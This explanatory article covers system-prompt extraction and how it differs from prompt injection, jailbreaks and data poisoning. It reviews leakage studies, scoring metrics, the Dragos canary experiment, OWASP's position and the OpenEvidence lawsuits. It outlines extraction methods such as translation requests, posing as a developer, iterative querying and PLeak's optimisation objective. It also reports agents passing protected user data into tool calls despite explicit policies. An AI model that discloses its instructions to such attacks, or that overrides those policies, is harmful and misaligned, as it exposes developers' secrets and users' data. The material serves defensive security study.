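# What a leaked system prompt does: how prompt extraction differs from jailbreaks and data poisoning, and when it enables targeted injection

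## What is a system prompt, and what counts as extracting it?

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to set the model's role, rules and tools. A bank's assistant and a camping shop's help desk may run on the same model and differ largely because of this text, which users normally do not see. Prompt extraction, also called prompt leaking, means getting an application to disclose its system prompt, word for word or in substance. Extraction does not change the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or its safety training. How useful the leaked prompt is to an attacker depends partly on whether knowing an application's rules makes it easier to write an effective attack on that application.

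### How an application assembles a request

Each time a user sends a message, the application builds one long input for the model. According to Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, this input usually contains system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. If the model can call functions, the application also adds tool schemas, which give each function's name, description and parameters. Hidden context is everything in this input that the user does not see.

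Alder Outdoor, an invented online shop, sells camping equipment and uses an LLM to answer its customers. Its system prompt allows refunds up to £200 without review if the reason code is DMG-3, names a tool, `issue_refund(order_id, amount, reason_code)`, and forbids the model to discuss the rules. When a customer writes that a tent arrived with a broken pole, the shop's software starts with the system prompt, adds the refund tool's schema and a passage it looks up in the returns policy, then appends the earlier messages and the new one. The model then replies to the customer or calls the refund tool.

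The rest of the shop's system determines what happens to that call. In version A, the shop's server checks every refund before paying it. This is enforcement outside the model, because ordinary software makes the check, and it holds regardless of what the model has read or written. In version B, the server pays any refund the model requests without checking it. The system prompt can be identical in both versions.

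Before the model processes the input, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into a single sequence. Markers in the sequence show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. Developers train their models to give the system prompt more weight, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. The model produces its answer one token at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it, regardless of their source. It has to be able to copy earlier text for ordinary tasks, such as when the Alder assistant quotes the returns policy or reads back an order number. A database can let a program use a table while denying the user permission to read it, but a prompt has no such access control. The instruction not to discuss the rules makes disclosure less likely, but it sits in the same sequence as the text it should protect, and the model can repeat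 that instruction too.

### Extraction and its neighbours

Prompt injection is untrusted text that the model follows as an instruction, against the developer's or the user's intent. A direct injection is in the user's own message. An indirect injection is in other content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool description. For example, an attacker might plant a command in an Alder product review, hoping the assistant will later retrieve it. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content or take actions that its safety training should make it refuse. Training-data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data to change its later behaviour.

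Extraction is a goal, and injection is one way of reaching it. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of injection. They typed their requests directly to a chatbot. For agents that operate a browser or a phone, they displayed the request as visible text on a web page, which the agent read and answered by typing. An attacker can also extract a prompt without injection. An earlier method that Li, Lin and colleagues tested, output2prompt, infers the hidden instructions from the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, without overriding any rule. Nayan and colleagues point out that injection and jailbreak techniques can aid extraction, but success at one of these objectives does not establish success at another.

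Nayan and colleagues count verbatim copies, near-verbatim copies and text that is equivalent in meaning as extraction, even if the attacker pieces the prompt together over several exchanges. At Alder Outdoor, a verbatim extraction would reproduce the refund paragraph as the developer wrote it. A partial one might yield only the code DMG-3. An attacker who reconstructs the substance might end up with a sentence in their own words saying that the shop refunds damaged goods under about £200 without human review.

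These degrees don't always correspond to how useful the extracted text is. A competitor who wants to copy the assistant would like the full wording, but somebody seeking an undeserved refund would find one correct reason code more useful than an exact copy of the paragraphs on tone and greeting.

The best-known early case of extraction was verbatim. Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023. Within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, used a direct injection to make it print its instructions, which included its internal codename, "Sydney", and a rule against disclosing that name. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained nearly the same list by posing as a developer at OpenAI, the company that supplied the underlying model. Both students got the rules by prompting the assistant rather than breaking into a server, and Microsoft then confirmed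 that the rules were genuine.

### Measuring what came out

Researchers testing an extraction attack usually have the original prompt, so they can compare the recovered text with it. The strictest score, exact match, counts a success only when the two are identical. Substring match is more lenient and also counts a success when the hidden text appears inside a longer output. The choice of score can change the measured leakage. When Nayan and colleagues ran two automated attacks on several models protected by their query filter, AdvGuard, leakage was 0.00 to 0.01 by exact match and 0.01 to 0.09 by substring match. Both scores would miss a good paraphrase, and Nayan and colleagues say that low measured leakage does not prove that no information got out.

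Textual similarity scores give partial credit. Two of the most common, BLEU and ROUGE-L, come from research on translation and summarising. BLEU counts short runs of words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. Li and colleagues give an example in which both are badly misleading. The target sentence is an instruction for an agent to consult the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and write a summary. One candidate reverses the meaning by requiring the agent to refuse to do each of these things, but it scores 59 on BLEU and 84 on ROUGE-L, out of 100. Another candidate conveys the right task in different words and layout, and scores 2.5 and 27.

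Li and colleagues therefore score an extraction along three dimensions. Write θ for the original prompt and θ′ for the recovered one.

- **Fidelity** is the similarity of the two texts, Sim(θ, θ′). Here they give most weight to a comparison of meaning across whole passages and to a measure of their own, structural keyword matching. The latter lists the identities, domain concepts, operational terms and constraints in the original, and gives the share of them that the recovered text contains.
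- **Functionality** is the similarity of behaviour. The researchers run one copy of the service on θ and another on θ′, put the same ordinary queries to both, and compare the outputs y: Sim(y_θ, y_θ′).
- **Adversarial utility** is the help that the recovered text gives to a later attack: the attack success rate with θ′ minus the rate without it. (An attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal.)

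Keyword matching comes closest to measuring whether the attacker has learned the facts. For Alder Outdoor, the keywords would include DMG-3, the £200 limit and `issue_refund`. An extraction containing all three would score well even if every sentence around them were worded differently from the original prompt.

Similarity of meaning is a less reliable measure of extraction than the paper's preference for it suggests. In one test, the hidden prompt belonged to a warehouse inventory bot. One of the older attacks extracted only a blank report form and a remark that the bot lacked the information to comply. This reply revealed the output format but none of the bot's functions or decision rules, yet it scored 83 for similarity of meaning. The paper's own attack recovered all three functions and the stock level that triggers a reorder, and it scored 85. On keywords, the older attack scored 43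 and the paper's attack scored 100. Tests on six agents showed the same weakness. Direct requests recovered no keywords from any of them but still scored between 53 and 63 for meaning, so a score in the fifties can evidently mean that the attacker learned nothing useful.

### When the prompt is an invention

Keyword matching measures how much of the original prompt was recovered, so it doesn't penalize additions. The text that scored 100 on the inventory bot also listed duties that appear nowhere in the original, including supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance.

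Such additions are to be expected, because a model asked for its instructions generates text that fits the request, and a fluent list of rules fits whether or not it matches the hidden one. A rule about supplier reliability, for example, is plausible for an inventory bot. Li and colleagues built a safeguard against this into their attack, ExtraHerO, which repeatedly rewrites its query based on each answer and counts the new words each round adds. If many new words keep appearing after the search has stopped changing direction, the program treats this as a sign that the model is making things up and restarts from a different point. Developers can also deliberately encourage false results. PromptKeeper, a defence that Nayan and colleagues describe, regenerates a suspicious answer using a dummy prompt in place of the real one.

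Outside the laboratory, only the developer can compare an alleged prompt with the original. Everyone else has to look for indirect evidence, by repeating the extraction in new sessions and with different methods, or by checking whether the application's behavior matches the text. Agreement between independent attempts is some evidence that the text is real, as it was with Sydney, but a model may also invent the same plausible text twice. Exact, arbitrary details are better evidence than generic instructions such as "be polite and helpful", which establish very little even when two sessions produce them. If two sessions both produce DMG-3, it very probably came from the prompt.

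### Longer prompts and narrower outputs

Much of the early work on extraction dealt with short prompts and chatbots that show the user everything they generate. To test extraction in less convenient conditions, Li and colleagues assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity and ran a simple attack, consisting of direct requests, against all of them.

| Level | What the prompt contains | Approximate length in tokens |
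|---|---|---|
| 1 | A role to play | 100 |
| 2 | A role, plus either formatting rules or tools | 250 |
| 3 | A role, formatting, tools and multi-step logic | 500 |
| 4 | The same, plus defences against extraction | 600 |
| 5 | Prompts from real commercial services, with any of these parts | 4,000 and more |

Extraction got steadily worse from level 1 to level 5 on every plotted measure of fidelity. It also got worse when a script passed on only the model's final answer, leaving out its reasoning and the trace of its tool calls. Someone attacking a deployed agent often sees this little or less, since the agent may show only the buttons it presses.

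The decline is credible, but its cause is unclear. Length, structure and defences all change as the levels rise, and the top level also uses real prompts instead of synthetic ones, so their effects cannot be separated. Direct requests were also not a strong attack. On the same 150 prompts, they recovered 17% of the keywords on average, while ExtraHerO, which recovers a prompt section by section and uses each recovered part to frame the next request, recovered 31%. On the six agents, ExtraHerO's keyword score ranged from 4% to 77%. It did worst on SeeAct, a web agent with unusually wordy tool descriptions. All of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for current models.

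Direct requests and ExtraHerO also differ in what they recover. Direct requests had the higher average BLEU score, 11 against 5, but the spread of their scores was more than twice that average. This suggests that they mostly fail but occasionally return a long stretch of the original prompt. ExtraHerO seldom recovered the wording but recovered the gist much more regularly. A developer who searches outgoing messages for sentences from the prompt would catch the occasional verbatim leak but could miss the more frequent paraphrases.

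### Disclosure by other routes

A system prompt can also become public without the model revealing it. Applications send it along with their requests, and many send those requests to a model on somebody else's computers. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports an experiment on what happens to prompts there. His employer, the industrial security company Dragos, planted canary tokens, which are bait that raises an alarm when someone uses it, in about two million prompts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, the team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, each with its own web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone used a key, Dragos could tell that somebody had read a prompt, and which one.

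The bait exposed attackers inside three hosting providers. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest breach went back to mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, and they tried some of the keys within hours. The providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

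Some leaks needed no break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the affair, describes a resale market where the lowest bidder takes each request and can read and keep the customer's prompts by switching on logging. It also relays a point from Dragos that matters for system prompts: a request often passes through more than one intermediary on its way to the model, and each of them sees the whole prompt and reply.

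The companies' own notices confirm part of this. OpenRouter routes customers' requests to many hosting providers, and its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had dropped three of them. OpenRouter also removed 125 endpoints from its "zero data retention" category, some purely as a precaution, and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. *Security event*, a notice from the hosting provider Together AI, told customers of an incident involving some of the prompts they had submitted in June and July 2026.

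None of this is prompt extraction as defined above. A thief who copies the request gets the complete, exact hidden context, along with the customer's messages and any credentials in the text, without having to wonder whether the model made it up. Training a model to refuse extraction attempts doesn't prevent this, and neither does filtering incoming questions. Nayan and colleagues explicitly exclude compromised infrastructure from what AdvGuard should stop. If Alder Outdoor found its DMG-3 rule on a public forum, its chat logs might show who got the assistant to reveal it. They might equally show nothing, and the shop would then have to ask its hosting provider.

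## What do leaked prompts contain, and is disclosure a harm in itself?

Most laboratory tests of extraction use prompts that the researchers wrote or collected, so they show how well an attack works but not what developers put in the prompts of real products. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on 1,200 publicly available applications, nearly nine in ten of which leaked their prompts. The leaked text was mostly ordinary working instructions, though a few prompts also contained things like a live key or a home address. Everyone agrees that leaking a key does harm, but people disagree about whether leaking ordinary instructions does.

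### Twelve hundred deployed applications

The applications came from six platforms where people build and share chatbots and agents: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Yang and colleagues picked 200 from each, covering a range of popularity, purpose and category. On the GPT Store and Poe, an application is often little more than a hidden prompt on top of a general model, while the other four platforms also support tools and multi-step workflows. The attack queries came from collections that security enthusiasts had posted online, so the study measures roughly what a patient amateur could extract. The researchers sent each query to each application ten times, because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time.

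The researchers had no original prompts to compare the results with, so they asked developers who had left contact details whether the recovered text was genuine. For the other applications, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies to the same query had the same content and two researchers, reading the logs separately, both judged it a leak.

By this test, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked. The rate was 81% on the most resistant platform and 93.5% on the least resistant. The paper labels the platforms A to F without naming them.

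The seven-in-ten rule can overcount or undercount leaks. Some of the 1,064 leaks may be fabrications, since a model can invent the same plausible prompt repeatedly. The rule also misses an application that revealed its prompt in three replies out of ten, although an attacker needs only one. Neither error looks large enough to reduce the 89% to a small number.

About 52% of the leaking applications, some 550, had an instruction in the prompt not to reveal it, and some developers had marked the text as confidential. Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. But the figure doesn't show how much protection they give, because the researchers couldn't read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak and so couldn't count how many had the same kind of instruction.

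To see why the instructions fail, the researchers looked inside three small open models. When a model computes its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, which determines how much that token contributes. Write A_def for the average attention on the tokens of the defensive instruction, and A_adv for the average attention on the tokens of the attacker's query. The defence's share is then

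A_def / (A_def + A_adv).

This share tended to be lower in attacks that succeeded than in attacks that failed, starting from the first token of the reply. The raw scores behind the weights differed only slightly, with the words of the query a little closer to what the model was about to write than the words of the defence were. But the model converts scores into weights with softmax, an exponential function that turns a small lead into a large one. The link between a low share and a successful attack is a correlation. A model that is about to comply with a request will attend to that request anyway, so the low share could be partly a result of the defence failing.

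### A code that models were told to guard

Other samples also show high leak rates. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Ogundoyin and colleagues, who found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to extraction. The paper's own study, Nevan, tests the underlying models rather than applications. It covered the text models listed on OpenRouter, a routing service, on 6 October 2026, which came to 363 entries after duplicates were removed. Every model got the same short system prompt, containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher for much of the campaign, then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code. The software blanked out the code in everything the agent read, so the agent couldn't carry it from one model to the next. A capture counted only if the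 exact code appeared in a reply.

The agent got the code from 296 models and failed to get it from 50. The researchers discarded the other 17, for instance because they produced only audio. The agent therefore succeeded with 82% of the catalogue, or 86% of the models that could answer.

Most captures took little effort. A single message asking the model to translate or reword its system prompt was enough for 183 models, even though the system prompt forbade disclosure by translation. The remaining models were much harder. Late in the campaign, about 2,700 more conversations produced one new capture.

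The fifty that resisted include most of the newest models from the leading American companies, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Slightly older models from these companies, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5, did not resist, and neither did several strong Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Newer models didn't always do better, since GPT-5 resisted but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not.

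A developer who builds on a current top model therefore has a better chance of keeping a short code from a determined user than the 1,200-application study suggests. But many applications run on cheaper or older models, and Serpa and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't reveal the code, this shows only that these particular attempts failed. The exact-match test also misses paraphrase, so a model that never prints the code might still explain its rules in other words. Because the code was a meaningless string, the results also don't show how a model would treat a recognisable secret, such as a credit card number.

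### What came out, and what it can do

Yang and colleagues sorted what the leaking applications disclosed into six kinds. (An API key, in the fifth row, is a password that a program uses to identify itself to another service.)

| Kind of content | Share of leaking applications | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic | 100% | Task descriptions and operating rules |
| Workflow information | 5.1% | How the application calls its tools, workflow names, input and output parameters |
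| Knowledge-base content | 4.7% | Private documents belonging to the application |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | Names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | API keys, private API endpoints, system identifiers |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | Rules for protecting the underlying model against jailbreaks and injections |

The five rarer kinds add up to 15.1%, so about 85% of the leaking applications disclosed working instructions and nothing else on the list. That share may be higher, because one prompt can contain several of the rarer kinds.

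Serpa and colleagues use a 16-character string to illustrate why the kind of content leaked matters so much. If the system prompt contains only an instruction to protect the string, a leak shows that the model followed a user's request over the developer's instruction, but it harms nobody. If the string is an API key, whoever reads it can run up charges on the owner's account. If it opens a customer database, the leak amounts to credential theft and may lead to a data breach.

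Yang and colleagues found a case of the second sort. The developer of a popular travel planner had put a key for the mapping service Amap into the system prompt so that the application could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could then use the key without going through the model. Leaking a live key is a breach in itself, and misuse can follow quickly. People who copied the bait prompts that Dragos planted tried some of the keys within hours. The owner can stop further misuse by cancelling the key, as the travel planner's developer did after hearing from the researchers. The 1.6% figure probably overstates how common such cases are, since it also counts private endpoints and system identifiers. An endpoint is only an address, and it gives no access by itself if the server requires a credential.

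Leaking personal data is also harmful without a second attack, and a home address can't be cancelled. Yang and colleagues wrote directly to 368 developers. Many who replied were surprised that a user could extract their prompt, and some then removed their personal details from it.

Knowledge-base content is harder to judge. Leaking a returns policy that any customer can read does no harm, but a stranger reading a client's file is a breach of confidentiality and may create legal duties. The 4.7% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

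Together, the three kinds that can do damage without a further attack appeared in at most 9.2% of the leaking applications. If they often occurred in the same prompts, the share could be as low as 4.7%.

The other kinds of leaked content do harm only after a further step. An attacker can learn from workflow information which functions exist and what they accept, but still has to get a tool to run. If Alder Outdoor's prompt leaks, its readers learn about `issue_refund`. In version A of the shop, a cheat still has to get past the server's check on every refund, while in version B the cheat only has to persuade the model. If internal defence rules leak, an attacker still has to write something that gets round them. These rules may matter more than their share suggests. Yang and colleagues found them mainly on one platform, and they were rules for guarding the underlying model, so a single leak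 could help against other applications built on it.

That leaves functional logic, which leaked in every case. Someone who reads an instruction to be warm and concise learns almost nothing, because anyone who has chatted with the assistant knows it already. Other rules are more sensitive. Knowing the amount below which nobody reviews a refund helps a cheat, though only as a first step. An instruction to steer customers away from the cheaper tent would embarrass the shop even without an attack.

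Agents that use tools can disclose context without showing it in a reply, by copying it into the arguments of a tool call, which the user often can't see. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave five DeepSeek and Claude configurations an invented customer profile and a planted memo claiming that the next step required details such as income and age. The configurations passed on protected details in 20.8% to 75.0% of their sessions. An explicit policy forbade this in 90 of the 120 sessions, and the models did it anyway in 40 of those 90. Each configuration had only 24 sessions, and no data left the test machine, so the percentages are rough and don't measure how often this happens in real use. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, found that malicious tools can also obtain users' prompts, conversation histories and lists of installed tools. These cases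 usually expose the user, who didn't write the hidden context and may not know what is in it.

### The argument that prompts are not secrets

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states this view most plainly, saying that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that disclosing one "does not present the real risk". The entry is part of the top ten risks for LLM applications published by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose lists of software risks are widely used.

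OWASP's main reason is that when a leak does serious damage, the underlying flaw is in the application's design. Either the developer stored a password in the prompt, or the application relied on the model to enforce user permissions that ordinary software should have checked. Hiding the prompt would fix neither flaw. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by using the application and watching how it responds.

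This second point holds for tone, formatting and refusals, which show in the replies, but not for arbitrary details. Nobody would infer the reason code DMG-3 from the Alder assistant's replies about tents, or guess an API key from ordinary conversation.

One of OWASP's examples shows how much the harm from disclosure depends on the rest of the system. A bank's chatbot has a system prompt stating that a customer may transfer $5,000 a day and borrow $10,000 in total. According to OWASP, someone who learns this can bypass the limits. That is true if the limits exist only in the prompt. If the bank's server enforces them, the attacker has learned only two figures that the bank may well publish in its terms and conditions. The underlying flaw is the missing check, and OWASP itself advises putting such checks outside the model.

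The findings of Yang and colleagues largely support the OWASP position. About 85% of the leaking applications disclosed only working instructions, which does no obvious security damage unless somebody mounts a further attack or the instructions have commercial value. However, even when the flaw lies in an application's design, the leak can be how it causes harm. The travel planner's key should never have been in the prompt, and disclosure put it within reach of strangers. OWASP would hardly disagree, since it lists stolen credentials as its first attack scenario. A developer who took "not a secret" to mean "nothing to worry about" would be wrong for up to one in eleven leaking applications.

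Anthropic began publishing the main system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024, though its early releases left out the instructions for tools. xAI published the system prompts of its Grok chatbot in May 2025. These releases show that a prompt can be public without ruining the product, but both companies sell access to models that a rival cannot rebuild from a prompt. A developer whose whole product is a prompt on the GPT Store has more to lose from disclosure.

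Other companies' prompts have become public without their consent. Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of system prompts that outsiders extracted from more than 30 AI products, including the coding assistants Cursor and Devin. The collections also include details of how the products' tools fit together. One way to start testing the claim that a leaked prompt lets a rival copy a product would be to look for copies of these products.

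### The argument that prompts are property

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property. They compare them to the program logic of conventional software, with the model as the general-purpose engine that runs it. On this view, the 100% is the most important number in the table, because every leaked prompt contained enough of the application's rules for a competitor to reconstruct or clone the application.

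The study doesn't test that last step, since its researchers never built a clone. They list as a limitation that their leakage scores are proxies and don't measure how useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker. They suggest that future work assess whether extracted prompts help people clone applications. The functionality score that Li and colleagues use roughly tests this.

Until someone runs such a test on deployed products, a prompt's value has to be judged by what else the product contains. A rival who obtains the prompt has nearly everything if the application is just a hidden prompt on a model that anyone can rent, but still lacks most of the product if it depends on private data, tools and accounts. The 1,200 applications included both kinds, and the 100% figure does not distinguish between them.

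Trade-secret law offers a stronger reason to count disclosure as a harm. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information can qualify as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily ascertain it by proper means. A prompt that qualified would lose its trade-secret status if a leak made it public, so the leak would harm the owner even without a second attack.

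In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that a Pathway co-founder had repeatedly tried to trick OpenEvidence's assistant into revealing its full prompt. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, OpenEvidence alleged that obtaining the prompt would have diminished or extinguished its competitive advantage. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or described any misappropriation, and that the federal computer-fraud statute doesn't apply to public websites.

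The court never decided whether the prompt was a trade secret. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025, after Doximity, another competitor it was suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). The dismissal was without prejudice, which left OpenEvidence free to sue again, and it said it would press the same allegations in another suit. At about the same time, OpenEvidence settled a third case, against Veracity Health, on terms that were not immediately available (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

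That left the suit against Doximity, which OpenEvidence had filed in June 2025. *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes the case. OpenEvidence accused Doximity's executives and staff of posing as doctors to get into its system and of using prompt injection to extract confidential information. Doximity denied everything and countersued for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claim and relied instead on claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns let both sides' claims go ahead.

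The two companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). They were still exchanging evidence, so no court ruled on whether extracting a prompt is unlawful or whether the prompt was legally a trade secret. OpenEvidence's decision to drop its trade-secret claim is weak evidence about the claim's merits, since a company may drop a claim because it expects to lose or because proving it would mean showing the secret to its opponent's lawyers.

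Chambers concludes that the Pathway case raised the main questions but left them unanswered, including what counts as "readily ascertainable" by proper means when the information is inside a public chatbot. If queries that anyone can copy from the internet extract the prompts of nearly nine in ten applications, it is hard to argue that the typical prompt is difficult to obtain. But the means also matter legally, and a court might well decide that tricking a chatbot is improper, however easy it is. A court would also have to decide whether a line in the prompt forbidding disclosure is a reasonable measure, given that such lines failed in about 550 of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested.

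A company that took OWASP's wording literally and stopped treating its prompt as confidential would weaken any trade-secret claim it later brought. A company can follow the engineering advice and still keep its prompt confidential. Alder Outdoor, for example, could forbid extraction in its terms of service and limit which employees see the prompt, while having its server check every refund as though the prompt were already public. The lawyer Sarah Tishler drew a similar lesson from the Doximity case, that companies should think about how they protect their trade secrets and how their terms of service can help.

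## How does prompt extraction differ from a jailbreak?

OpenEvidence's lawsuits were about attempts to extract confidential text from its medical assistant. A jailbreak would instead have made the assistant give harmful answers, such as advice on poisoning a patient, and could have done so without revealing its instructions.

### What each attack breaks

A jailbreak usually breaks a rule set by the company that made the model. For example, that company trains the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and that training carries over to every application built on the model. A rule against disclosing the system prompt comes from the developer of one application. Alder Outdoor's refund paragraph is harmless to read, and the model's maker has never seen it, so safety training gives the model no reason to treat it differently from the returns policy it quotes to customers.

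Nearly half of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues tested had no instruction against disclosing the system prompt, so an attacker could breach the developer's confidentiality without the model disobeying any instruction.

The division is less clear when the same company makes the model and writes the system prompt, as with ChatGPT or the Claude apps, because the prompt may contain some of the company's safety rules. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found that the safety instructions in its app's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than with no system prompt. Extracting such a prompt reveals the safety rules but doesn't remove them, because the app still sends them to the model with every request.

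The two attacks also have different standards of success. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces any content of the forbidden kind, so testers can work from a fixed list of harmful requests, such as AdvBench. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdvBench contains 500 harmful instructions and scores replies by looking for keywords. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) consider prompt leaking a much stricter goal because they require the output to match one particular text word for word.

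An extraction has to match the system prompt's content, even if it is only a paraphrase, but a jailbreak can count as successful when the answer is invented. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to make GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, name the people in photographs, which OpenAI had trained it not to do. They counted any real name as a success, even the wrong one. Their automated attack got a name for 59% of the photographs and the correct name for 52%.

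Extracting Alder's prompt gives someone information about one application, which stays accurate until the shop rewrites its rules. A jailbreak gives them the harmful answer itself, and perhaps a method that works on other applications running on the same model. Anthropic has proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks by severity, because some unblock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs. Its scale for cyberattacks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that the criteria include how much capability the attacker gains and how broad the gain is. Extracting a refund policy would presumably rate zero on both criteria.

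### Injection is a means

A jailbreak, like an extraction, is a result, while prompt injection is a method. Serpa and colleagues set this out with two symbols. An application has an original task, t_o, and the attacker's text contains another task, t_i. The injection succeeds when the model completes t_i instead of t_o. The injected task can be anything, so whether an injection is also an extraction or a jailbreak depends on what t_i asks for. Alder Outdoor's assistant could suffer an injection with any of four results:

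| What the injection achieves | Extraction? | Jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's message gets the assistant to print its refund paragraph, including the code DMG-3 | Yes | No |
| A customer's message gets it to explain how to make a firebomb from stove fuel | No | Yes |
| A customer persuades it to play a character who has no rules, and it does both of these things | Yes | Yes |
| A planted product review makes it recommend one brand of stove to everybody | No | No |

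The planted review is bad for Alder's customers, but it is neither prompt extraction nor a jailbreak. It reveals no hidden text, and safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to recommend a stove.

Jailbreaking, like extraction, doesn't require an injection. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it without a system prompt can jailbreak it even though there are no developer instructions to override.

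Some researchers define these terms differently. Nayan and colleagues treat injection as an objective, namely overriding an application's instructions. Xia and colleagues criticize earlier surveys for dividing attacks into jailbreaks and injections, which produced overlapping categories. Some overlap is unavoidable when one category is a result and the other is a method. To avoid this, Xia and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the input involved, with leakage as the main threat to system prompts and jailbreaks as the main threat from user prompts.

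### Models that refuse harmful requests can still leak

The distinction between prompt extraction and jailbreaks would matter less in practice if safety training also protected system prompts. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) tested whether it does, using a set of tests they call SPE-LLM. They attacked three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2) and two much larger commercial ones (GPT-4 and GPT-4.1). One attack split the request into steps, another gave examples of the kind of answer wanted, and the third placed the request among harmless questions. The system prompts came from three public collections, two of short prompts and one of longer prompts. They counted an attempt as a success if the recovered text scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the original.

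Each model has nine results, one for each attack on each collection. The averages below are simple means of the nine.

| Model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 67.3% | 99.0% | 88% |
| Falcon-3 | 53.5% | 95.2% | 81% |
| Gemma-2 | 68.0% | 89.4% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 45.5% | 99.2% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7% | 80.0% | 53% |

GPT-4 leaked its system prompt about as readily as the small models did. Das and colleagues conclude that basic safety training is not enough to protect a system prompt, and the GPT-4 figures are hard to explain otherwise. But they didn't measure how well any of the five models refuses harmful requests, and say only that the GPT models reportedly do this better than small models. The study therefore can't show how closely resistance to extraction is related to resistance to jailbreaks, and GPT-4.1's lower leak figures are consistent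 with both improving over time.

The researchers got these results without telling the models to keep the prompt secret. When they added that instruction, the attacks' success rate fell to 0% against both GPT models on all three collections but stayed between 65% and 75% against Gemma-2. This suggests that GPT-4 had leaked largely because nobody had told it the text was confidential, and models are trained to do what users ask. The 0% results offer developers limited reassurance. The paper gives the same figure for all three attacks in every row of this test, so it is unclear whether the researchers ran each attack separately. Similar instructions also failed in many of the deployed applications that Yang and colleagues tested.

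A better test would measure resistance to jailbreaks and to prompt extraction in the same models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, comes close. On jailbreaks, the fast version of GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-4o. It gave safe replies at rates between 0.934 and 0.978 across four kinds of harmful request, always within 0.007 of GPT-4o's rate. But OpenAI noted that the new model had got worse on two tests of whether it puts the developer's instructions above the user's. One tested whether a user could extract a secret from the system prompt, and the other whether a user could make the model say a forbidden phrase. OpenAI's comment doesn't separate the two.

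Attack methods don't transfer automatically either. PLeak, the program that Hui and colleagues built, searches for a query that makes a model repeat its prompt, and practises on prompts that the researchers already have. Write p for a practice prompt of n tokens and q for the query. The program tries to minimise

L(q) = − Σ_p (1/n) Σ_i log Pr(p_i | p, q, p_1, …, p_{i−1}),

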